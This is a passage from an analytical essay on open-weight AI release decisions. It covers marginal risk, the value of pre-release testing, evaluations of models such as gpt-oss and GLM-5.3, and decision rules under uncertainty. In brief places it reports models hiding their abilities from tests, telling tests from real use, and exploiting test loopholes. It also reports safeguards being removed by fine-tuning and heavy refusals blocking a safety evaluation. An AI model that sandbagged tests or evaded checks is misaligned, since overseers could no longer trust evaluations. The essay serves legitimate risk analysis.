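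Some commenters thought Greenblatt had left out ways publication could increase the larger danger. Pandemics might damage a society's ability to make good decisions just when it needed to manage advanced AI. A state that could not build a leading model, such as North Korea, could adapt one that someone else had published. A model might also hide its abilities during its developer's tests and spread out of control after publication. Because Greenblatt's conclusion depends on a small net reduction in a very large risk, even modest effects like these could reverse it.

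One sceptic suspected that AI companies and their employees exaggerate the danger of open models because they profit from closed ones. The sceptic pointed out that the internet and encryption also help terrorists, and that governments once tried to restrict encryption. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to seek independent estimates, but it does not show that the danger is small. Another commenter recalled that users had found that xAI's Grok 3 would help with chemical weapons and planning assassinations. The company then rushed to correct the model, which it could not have done if users had downloaded their own copies.

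### When rare disasters decide the sum

Expected values are hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme losses make up much of the average. Pandemic deaths follow this pattern. The median attack in the record Alexander cited killed nobody, but one that started a pandemic could kill more people than all the others combined.

The invented example changes a great deal if it includes such an event. Suppose that publishing also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster worth -10,000, and that the chance of the model being safe falls slightly to make room for it:

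0.899 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ -2

The disaster is a hundred times less likely than the ordinary bad outcome but adds just as much to the expected loss. Including it lowers the expected value of release from 8 to −2. If the chance of disaster were one in ten thousand, the expected value would be about 7 and the developer would publish.

It is hard to tell from experience which of these two probabilities is right. If an event has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a century will pass without it. A hundred years without the event would therefore be weak evidence against Greenblatt's figure, even if the technology had not changed. So the most important part of the calculation has the least data to support it.

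Leaving such speculative disasters out of the calculation has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero, which is a much bolder claim than one in a thousand. A more useful approach is to work out what probability would change the decision. In the example, publishing stops being worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeds about one in 1,250. The developer can then ask people who study pandemics or cyberattacks whether a risk that high is credible. If these experts can't agree, the developer can look for precautions that make the disaster less likely, such as DNA screening, or consider decision rules that don't use probabilities.

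Rare events can also account for most of the expected benefit. Greenblatt's case for open weights relies on slightly reducing the chance of an even larger catastrophe, so a critic who rejects tiny probabilities on principle would have to reject that benefit too. However, a published model could lead to a biological attack in fewer steps than it could lead, through years of research, to a safer AI system. A cautious planner might therefore reasonably trust the estimate of harm more than the estimate of benefit, though neither is precise.

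Expected value also treats 1,000 certain deaths as equal to a 0.1 per cent chance of a million deaths. Many people would consider the second worse, because a society may not recover from losing so many people at once. A planner who agrees can give very large losses extra weight in the table, but has to choose the weight by judgement rather than calculation.

### When the baseline moves with each release

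Analysts measure marginal risk against the models already available, so each release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* warned in 2025 of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous model without noticing. The 2026 edition repeats the warning (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

In another invented example, a regulator permits any release that adds an expected loss of at most 4 compared with the models already public. Developers publish ten models in turn, each adding an expected loss of 3 and an expected gain of 2.

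| Release (invented example) | Loss added by this release | Total loss so far | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Fifth | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Tenth | 3 | 30 | 20 |

The regulator approves every release because each adds an expected loss of 3, which is below the limit of 4. Together, the ten models have expected losses of 30 and expected gains of 20. If a developer had asked to go from the original baseline to the tenth model in one step, the regulator would have refused, because 30 is far above the limit. Lowering the limit may not help. As the forum post *marginal risk is bs* observes, a developer can keep each increase small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Under a limit of 2, twenty releases that each added 1.5 would reach the same total loss.

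The regulator could have avoided the problem by calculating the full expected value of each release. This was 2 − 3, or −1, so the regulator would have refused the first one. If every step has a positive net value compared with the step before, the total must be positive too. Small steps add up to a bad result when the decision-maker looks only at added risk, or uses different baselines for gains and losses. At the fifth release, for example, a developer might compare the total gain of 10 with the added loss of 3 and claim a net benefit of 7. Analysts may also round each small added loss down to zero, which leaves the total loss out of their figures.

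Companies have some freedom to choose a convenient baseline. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections once a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. If two companies have such policies, each can use the other's latest release to justify weakening its own protections further.

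One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as choosing between marginal assessments and standards set at a particular point in time. Against a fixed baseline, the regulator in the example would see the total loss rise from 3 to 30. But a fixed baseline can also mislead. Suppose an eleventh model would add no harm, because criminals could do everything it allows with the tenth. It would still look very dangerous when measured from the original baseline, even though withholding it would prevent no harm.

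It makes sense to keep both figures, because the added loss shows what one release would change, while the total shows whether society has accepted more danger than it should. If it has, governments may need to strengthen defences or set a common limit on later releases. NTIA warns that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether accumulated capability gains call for a different release threshold. Their threshold also depends on how well society can withstand harm at the time, so better defences could justify a higher one.

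*Marginal risk is bs* suggests another possibility, a limit on how fast the total expected loss may grow, but notes that nobody seems to have proposed it. In the invented example, the regulator might allow an increase of 6 a year, however many releases that involved. A developer would then gain nothing by dividing a large step into small ones. A single company could not enforce such a limit, because it controls only its own models and the total depends on everyone's.

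## What can testing before release tell the decision-maker?

In the invented example, the 10 per cent chance of danger is the developer's estimate before testing the model. A test result can raise or lower that estimate, and if it rises above the break-even chance of one in six, the developer should change its decision. The value of information is how much the developer can expect a result to improve its decision. The developer can calculate this value before the test to help judge whether the test is worth running.

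### What a test is worth

Suppose first that a test could reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. Without it, the developer publishes and has an expected value of 8. With it, the developer publishes a safe model for +20 and keeps a dangerous one private for 0:

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 18 − 8 = 10, and no test for this danger can be worth more than that.

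Real tests miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about some safe ones. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 models like the one in the example, 10 would be dangerous and 90 safe, with these results:

| Test result (invented example) | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger after this result | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
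| Alarm | 8 | 9 | 8 in 17, or 47% | Keep private |
| Clear | 2 | 81 | 2 in 83, or 2.4% | Publish |

The developer releases only the 83 models that the test clears. Of these, 81 are safe and bring a benefit of 20 each, while 2 are dangerous and cause a loss of 100 each, so the average over all 100 models is (81 × 20 − 2 × 100) / 100 = 14.2. The average without the test is 8, so the test is worth 14.2 − 8 = 6.2. Perfect knowledge would add another 3.8 by avoiding the average loss of 2 from missed dangers and 1.8 from false alarms.

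A weaker test might catch only 40 per cent of dangerous models while still clearing 90 per cent of safe ones. It would flag 4 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. A flagged model would have a 4 in 13, or 31 per cent, chance of being dangerous, so the developer should still keep it private. Six dangerous models would be released along with 81 safe ones. The expected value would be (81 × 20 − 6 × 100) / 100 = 10.2, so the test is worth 2.2 even though it misses most dangerous models.

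A test that catches only 15 per cent of dangerous models adds no expected value, because the developer would learn slightly more about its model but make the same choice. An alarm would raise the chance of danger from 10 to 14 per cent, which is still below the one-in-six threshold for withholding the model, so the developer should publish whatever the result.

Even the better test doesn't help the developer decide if the initial chance of danger is so low or so high that no result would change the decision. If that chance is 1 per cent, an alarm raises it to only about 7 per cent, and the developer should still publish. If it is 50 per cent, a clear result lowers it to 18 per cent, and the developer should still keep the model private. Testing also can't help a company decide whether to publish if it has already committed to a date, though the company may learn how to improve the model.

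These calculations assume that the developer knows how often its test is wrong. Nobody knows this for catastrophic misuse, because measuring how often a test misses dangerous models would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A test that finds no danger can still be useful if, for example, it lowers the chance of danger from 10 to 2.4 per cent. But if the test catches fewer than the 80 per cent of dangerous models that the developer assumes, the developer will trust that lower figure too much.

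### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open models have often reported how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this measures only the published version, which attackers can alter. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they therefore trained altered versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

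They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how relevant to biological threats | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
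| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in real laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
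| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The version meant for the public scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Testing only the public version would have shown that its refusals worked, but not how well the model could answer the questions.

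The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Some of the scores also had margins of error several points wide, so a one-point lead over o3 is not meaningful.

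Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, along with other considerations, such as the available safeguards. The tests were valuable to that decision only if a bad enough result would have stopped or changed the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 to do more safety testing, which is some evidence that a bad result could have had that effect. But they object that OpenAI compared its model with a shifting baseline, used internal standards and had no outside oversight.

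### What testers found in later open models

According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable tests. Outsiders have since tested the leading open models, often after publication. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published on June 16, 2026, is a well-studied case.

The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

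Other testers reached similar conclusions about hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also placed GLM-5.2 near closed models from some months earlier, but found it less reliable. The model often completed the early stages of a long simulated attack but never finished one.

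The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. It completed its assessment on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. The result could help defenders prepare and inform decisions about later models, but it came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After Z.ai published the weights, Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries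 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

On one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in such findings, but Irregular's results support the general picture, as does an estimate by the American standards agency NIST that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

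Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to publicly available software. Memorised code played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some attempts the memorised code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but this would not help it find flaws in software it has never seen.

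Reflection AI tested its first open-weight model, Beam, before release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of human control, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. The rating therefore measures marginal risk, and its baseline rises as other developers publish better models.

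### A trial in a biology laboratory

A high score on written questions does not show that a model can help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

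The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

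Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

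This range is too wide to settle a release decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster without AI is 1 in 1,000, and that AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as success in the laboratory. The central estimate of 1.4 would add 0.4 in 1,000, while the upper end would add about 1.6 in 1,000. In the earlier example with a disaster worth −10,000, publishing stopped being worthwhile at an added chance of about 0.8 in 1,000, so the developer should publish the model if the central estimate is right but keep it private if the upper end is.

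The trial also could not measure how many people would attempt an attack, how they would get materials, or what a trained biologist could do with the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and tools make fewer mistakes. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and participants had it for only the last few days. The open model GLM-5.2 has since matched GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the trial, in CAISI's overall assessment. The trial therefore can't show how much current open models would help a novice.

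Even so, the trial gives developers a reason not to rely too heavily on warnings from written tests. The researchers chose the models for their high scores on biology questions, yet participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A developer that treated every expert-level score as proof of danger might withhold some models that would add little harm.

### How well safeguards last after publication

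The safeguards of a published model matter to the decision only if they survive attempts to remove them. The evidence on whether refusals survive is discouraging. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI altered refused almost no dangerous requests and kept its general abilities. Özcan and colleagues report that, after the release, people published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Anthropic also found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model still did most of its normal tasks.

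In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous ability grew with model size. If newer families follow the same pattern, testing only the safeguarded version will understate dangerous ability most for a developer's largest models.

A refusal score is more useful to a developer considering hosted access than to one considering publishing the weights. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests while answering 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures show ordinary users what to expect and may mean less casual misuse, but they do not show what Beam would do after a skilled user had altered it.

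Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to share if someone removes its refusals. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well on the biology tests.

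Halving some datasets therefore caused no obvious loss of biological ability, which gives little support to Greenblatt's estimate that filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third. But this is a mild measure, and stricter filtering could work better. Wallace and colleagues cite a more hopeful study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), which concludes that filtering can build safeguards that resist tampering. A developer should still test how much of the missing knowledge someone could restore with further training or supply by letting the model search the web.

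Developers also differ in what they filter out. Reflection AI removed duplicate text, sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training data, and says it will add filtering aimed at individual harms. A company's statement that it "filtered the data" is therefore little evidence that it removed weapons-related material, unless the company specifies what it removed.

### Improvements that come after the test

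A test measures a model with the tools and training methods available at the time. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of improvement comes from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can apply such techniques, including ones invented after the release.

The weaknesses testers found in open models suggest where improvements might come from. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was often because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. GLM-5.2 could begin long attacks but not finish them. Better software around a model could help with such problems by keeping track of progress or dividing the work among several copies. A low score may last if the model lacks knowledge, but it could rise quickly if the cause is poor organisation.

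In the invented example, a model with a clear result on the better test still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. Later improvements might also make a safe model dangerous. If the chance of that is above about 15 per cent, the total risk exceeds one in six, and the developer should keep the model private despite the clear result. This assumes that the improved model would still enable harm beyond what other public models made possible by then.

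A developer can allow for some of this by testing with the best tools it can find and publishing only models that score well below the level it considers dangerous. If it hosts the model, it can also repeat the tests with new tools as they appear and act on the results.

Some models also behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Repeating the same test would not fix this, because the same ability could stay hidden every time. A developer learns more from a different kind of test, such as having outside experts examine a version trained to show what it can do.

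## What should be chosen when the probabilities are unknown?

Even after thorough testing, a developer may not know whether the chance that its model is dangerous is closer to 1 per cent or to 40 per cent. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing in that position. Some use no probabilities at all, and others use a range of them. An invented example with four options shows how the rules differ:

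| Option (invented example) | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Open: publish the weights at once | +20 | -100 |
| Staged: widen access in steps and stop if harm appears | +14 | -30 |
| Hosted: offer access only through the developer's servers | +4 | -18 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The figures for open release and no release are the same as before. Staged release brings less benefit than open release if the model is safe, because most users have to wait, but does less harm if it is dangerous, because the developer may stop before publishing the weights. The hosted service here has few customers and weak monitoring, so its figures are worse than in the earlier expected-value example.

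If p is the chance of danger, the expected values are 20 − 120p for open release, 14 − 44p for staged release, 4 − 22p for hosted access and 0 for no release. Open release is best when p is below about 7.9 per cent, staged release is best between about 7.9 and 31.8 per cent, and no release is best above that. Hosted access is never best, because staged release is better than it whenever p is below about 45 per cent, and no release is better than it whenever p is above about 18 per cent.

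A developer that estimates the chance at 10 per cent should therefore choose staged release, which is worth 9.6, compared with 8 for open release. But if it can only narrow the chance to between 1 and 40 per cent, it could defend any option except hosted access.

### Planning for the worst case

The most cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the table are −100, −30, −18 and 0, so a developer following maximin releases nothing.

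John von Neumann devised this rule for games against an opponent. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, applied it to choices that depend on unknown facts about the world. He called it minimax because he worked with losses instead of gains. The chooser picks the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss, counting the cost of gathering evidence. Wald thought this was generally reasonable when the chooser started without known probabilities.

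Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice is the best choice for someone who holds the "least favourable" probabilities, which make the expected value of the best available decision as low as possible. In the table, the probabilities are least favourable when the chance of danger is 31.8 per cent or more, because no option then has an expected value above 0. A developer that follows maximin therefore acts as if it believed the chance of danger was at least that high, regardless of its evidence.

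Maximin ignores everything except the worst case. The developer would still release nothing if a safe release were worth +20,000, or if the chance of danger were one in a billion. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* illustrates this problem using a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 for heads and costs $5 for tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average, but someone who follows maximin refuses it because they might lose $5.

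*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) makes the more damaging objection that a person who applies maximin to plain gains and losses may have no use for evidence. Savage imagines someone with a ladder that might be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it is not. Under maximin, the owner throws the old ladder away however many tests suggest it is sound, because no test completely rules out the loss of 10. Savage calls the rule in this form "utterly untenable" for statistics.

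A developer that follows maximin still releases nothing if it has the better of the two invented tests in the last section, which catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones. Suppose it begins a staged release only if the test clears the model. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 if the model is safe and 0.2 × −30 = −6 if it is dangerous. Since −6 is worse than the 0 from releasing nothing, the test has no value to this developer.

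Supporters of maximin can reply that nobody should use it for coin bets or ladders, only for choices in which the probabilities are unknown, one option could be catastrophic, and another is sure to be acceptable. They can also point out that intelligent opponents look for the most harmful use of a published model, so planning for the worst attack makes more sense than planning for the worst weather.

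These replies make the rule more plausible, but they depend on "no release" being acceptable in every case, which may be false. Suppose a rival's model could cause harm that people would have prevented with this one, so that the worst outcome of no release is −40. If the other worst outcomes stay the same, maximin favours hosted access, whose worst outcome is −18. The choice therefore depends heavily on which disasters the developer has thought of for each option.

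### Weighing the best case against the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains the rule and the reasoning behind it. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worst:

score = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

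The chooser then takes the option with the highest score. With an optimism weight of 0 on the best outcome, the rule is the same as maximin. In the table, not releasing is best if that weight is below about 0.68, staged release is best from there to about 0.92, and open release is best above that.

These limits match the earlier ones for expected value because, with only two states, an optimism weight of 0.9 produces the same scores as a 10 per cent chance of danger. But the weight describes the developer's attitude, not a belief about the model. A reassuring test result should therefore lower the chance of danger, but it is no reason to raise the optimism weight.

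The two methods give different answers when there are more than two states. Suppose there is a third state in which the model helps petty criminals but not terrorists. One release plan is worth +20 if the model is safe, +15 in this middle state and −100 if the model is dangerous. Another is worth +20, −95 and −100 in the same three states. Both plans have the same best and worst outcomes, so they get the same Hurwicz score, although the first is clearly better.

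Hurwicz showed that anyone who accepts four plausible conditions has to ignore the middle outcomes in this way:

- The ranking of options is consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- An option that does at least as well in every state ranks at least as high, and one that does better in every state ranks higher.
- Only the payoffs matter, so swapping them between states changes nothing.
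- If two options each give the same payoff in state 1 as in state 2, merging those states doesn't change how the options compare.

The proof starts with two options. The first pays −100, −100 and +20 in three states, and the second pays +20, +20 and −100. Each option pays the same in states 1 and 2, so the chooser can merge those states. This leaves −100 and +20 for the first option and +20 and −100 for the second. These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the two options are equally good. A third option that pays −100, +20 and some amount in between is no worse than the first and no better than the second. Since those two are equally good, the amount in between makes no difference.

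This result is a stronger reason to doubt the conditions than to ignore middle outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* points out that the conditions contradict a slightly stronger principle, that an option is better if it does better in one state and no worse in any other. A reader of the post suggested that the result shows some probabilities are necessary, because without them the chooser has no principled way to weigh the middle outcomes.

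The condition about swapping payoffs is the easiest for a developer to reject. Arrow and Hurwicz's *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (published online in 2011) tried to characterise complete ignorance, and someone in that position has no reason to care which state brings which payoff. A developer with test results is not completely ignorant. If it has any reason to think its model is more likely to be safe than dangerous, it should prefer to have the good payoff in the safe state.

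### Choosing the smallest regret

Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, is the original source of the rule now called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given state and what the best option would have yielded there. The chooser finds the largest regret each option could bring and takes the option for which it is smallest. In the example, the best result is +20 if the model is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, so the regrets are:

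| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Hosted | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| No release | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The developer therefore chooses hosted access. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss. It also gives the developer a reason to test. With the better test, a developer that begins a staged release only after a clear result can expect a regret of 20 − 12.6 = 7.4 if the model is safe and 6 if it is dangerous. The test reduces its largest regret from 18 to 7.4.

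But hosted access is a strange choice, because it doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability. The developer could do better by tossing a coin between staged release and no release. On average, the coin toss brings +7 if the model is safe and −15 if it is dangerous, compared with +4 and −18 for hosted access. Few companies would decide this way, but a company with many similar models could release half of them in stages, keep the other half private, and expect a better total than if it hosted them all.

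The choice also depends on which options the developer considers:

| Options considered | Choice by minimax regret | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open, staged, hosted | Staged | 12 |
| Open, staged, hosted, no release | Hosted | 18 |
| Open, staged, no release | No release | 20 |

Adding "no release" to the list changes the developer's choice from staged release to hosted access, even though the developer doesn't choose the added option. Without that option, the best possible result with a dangerous model is −18, so staged release, at −30, has a regret of 12. With it, the best possible result is 0, and the regret for staged release rises to 30. The developer might reasonably drop hosted access from the list because it is never the best option, but the rule would then lead the developer to release nothing.

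The choice made by minimax regret can depend on which other options are listed, which is a serious problem for a model release because there are so many possible options. A company that needs the income may never list "no release", while a regulator may always list it. The two could then reach different answers even if they used the same rule and the same figures for the options they share. Someone could also change the answer by adding an option that nobody intends to take. Expected value, maximin and the Hurwicz rule with a fixed weight avoid this problem, because a new option changes the choice only if it is the best under the rule. Anyone who uses minimax regret should therefore repeat the calculation with plausible options added and removed, and be wary of a result that keeps changing.

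Savage suggested a better use for the rule, as a way for people with different beliefs to agree on a choice. His model is a jury whose members share values but disagree about the facts. Each member calculates how much worse each option is than the one they think best. The group then chooses the option for which the largest of these losses is smallest.

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent and another puts it at 40 per cent. The first prefers open release and thinks staged release would be 2.2 units worse. The second prefers no release and thinks staged release would be 3.6 units worse. At least one of them thinks each other option would be 11 or more units worse than their favourite, so staged release is a good compromise. Treating the choice as a compromise also makes it easier to defend the fact that it depends on which options are listed, because adding an option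 that some advisers want could reasonably change a compromise.

Savage found faults in this version too. He called it "flagrantly undemocratic", because one person's opinion counts as much as the same opinion held by a hundred. Members also have a reason to lie. If the cautious adviser claimed that the chance of danger was 90 per cent, the group would choose no release, as that adviser wanted. Companies and campaigners have strong reasons to exaggerate too, so the group should ask for the evidence behind each estimate before counting it.

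### Using a range of probabilities

A developer that can't settle on one probability may still be able to rule some out. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the theory of a rule for this case, maxmin expected utility. The developer works out each option's expected value at every probability it hasn't ruled out, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

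| Option | Lowest expected value if danger is 1% to 20% | Lowest expected value if danger is 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Open | -4 | -28 |
| Staged | 5.2 | -3.6 |
| Hosted | -0.4 | -4.8 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The developer chooses staged release if the range is 1 to 20 per cent, but releases nothing if it is 1 to 40 per cent. The rule is the same as maximising expected value if the range shrinks to one number, and the same as maximin if it stretches from 0 to 100 per cent.

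Many people's choices fit the rule. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate fits both choices, since preferring red suggests fewer than 30 black balls and preferring "black or yellow" suggests more than 30. Someone who assumes the least favourable mixture for each bet would make both choices. The rule explains these choices but doesn't show that they are wise.

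In the release example, only the top of the range matters, because every kind of release gets worse as the danger rises. A developer whose range is 1 to 40 per cent makes the same choice as one whose range is 39 to 40 per cent, even though the danger may be much lower in the first case. Ellsberg proposed to correct this by taking a weighted average of the lowest expected value and the expected value at the chooser's best estimate. With a best estimate of 10 per cent and a range of 1 to 40, staged release has an expected value of 9.6 at the best estimate and −3.6 at 40 per cent. It beats no release if the developer gives the best estimate more than about 27 per cent of the weight.

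The developer also has to decide how wide to make the range. If it includes every figure that any expert has suggested, one alarmed expert can determine the choice. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) studies decision-makers who take advice from several cautious experts. It shows that a natural condition for respecting the experts' shared opinions leads to a range made up of weighted averages of their estimates, where the decision-maker can consider many different sets of weights.

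Suppose that three experts put the chance of danger at 2, 10 and 40 per cent. If any weighting of their estimates is allowed, the range is 2 to 40 per cent and the developer releases nothing. If the developer decides that no expert should have more than half the weight, the range narrows to 6 to 25 per cent and it chooses staged release. The weights are a judgement about the experts, and the developer should choose them before seeing which option each set would lead to.

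### The Bayesian reply

Many decision theorists think the developer should estimate a probability anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes expected utility as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of a person's confidence, think an estimate can be reasonable without a long record of similar events. They would point out that a developer already acts on a probability, whether or not it states one. For example, staged release is the best choice by expected value only if the chance of danger is between about 7.9 and 31.8 per cent. Stating the estimate lets colleagues and critics challenge it.

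The estimate doesn't have to be exact. A developer that can't decide between 12 and 25 per cent should choose staged release either way, so it doesn't need a special rule for unknown probabilities.

A weaker form of the Bayesian reply is to treat the states as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. The best choice then depends on how the developer divides the possibilities into states. With two states, safe and dangerous, the chance of danger is 50 per cent and no release is best. But the developer could split the safe state into three, according to how widely people use the model. With four equally likely states, the chance of danger is 25 per cent and staged release is best, although the developer has learned nothing.

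Critics also object that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An estimate of 10 per cent might come from years of relevant data or from a guess. Bayesians can answer that this affects how much effort the developer should put into gathering more evidence, but that if it must choose now and can learn nothing more, both estimates should lead to the same choice. This answer is sound for one person with one opinion, but less useful to a government whose advisers put the danger at 1 per cent and 40 per cent. Their average depends on how much weight each adviser gets, which the advisers are likely to disagree about. The break-even points, 7.9 and 31.8 per cent, are more useful to the government than an average because they show which disagreements would change the decision.

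### The precautionary principle

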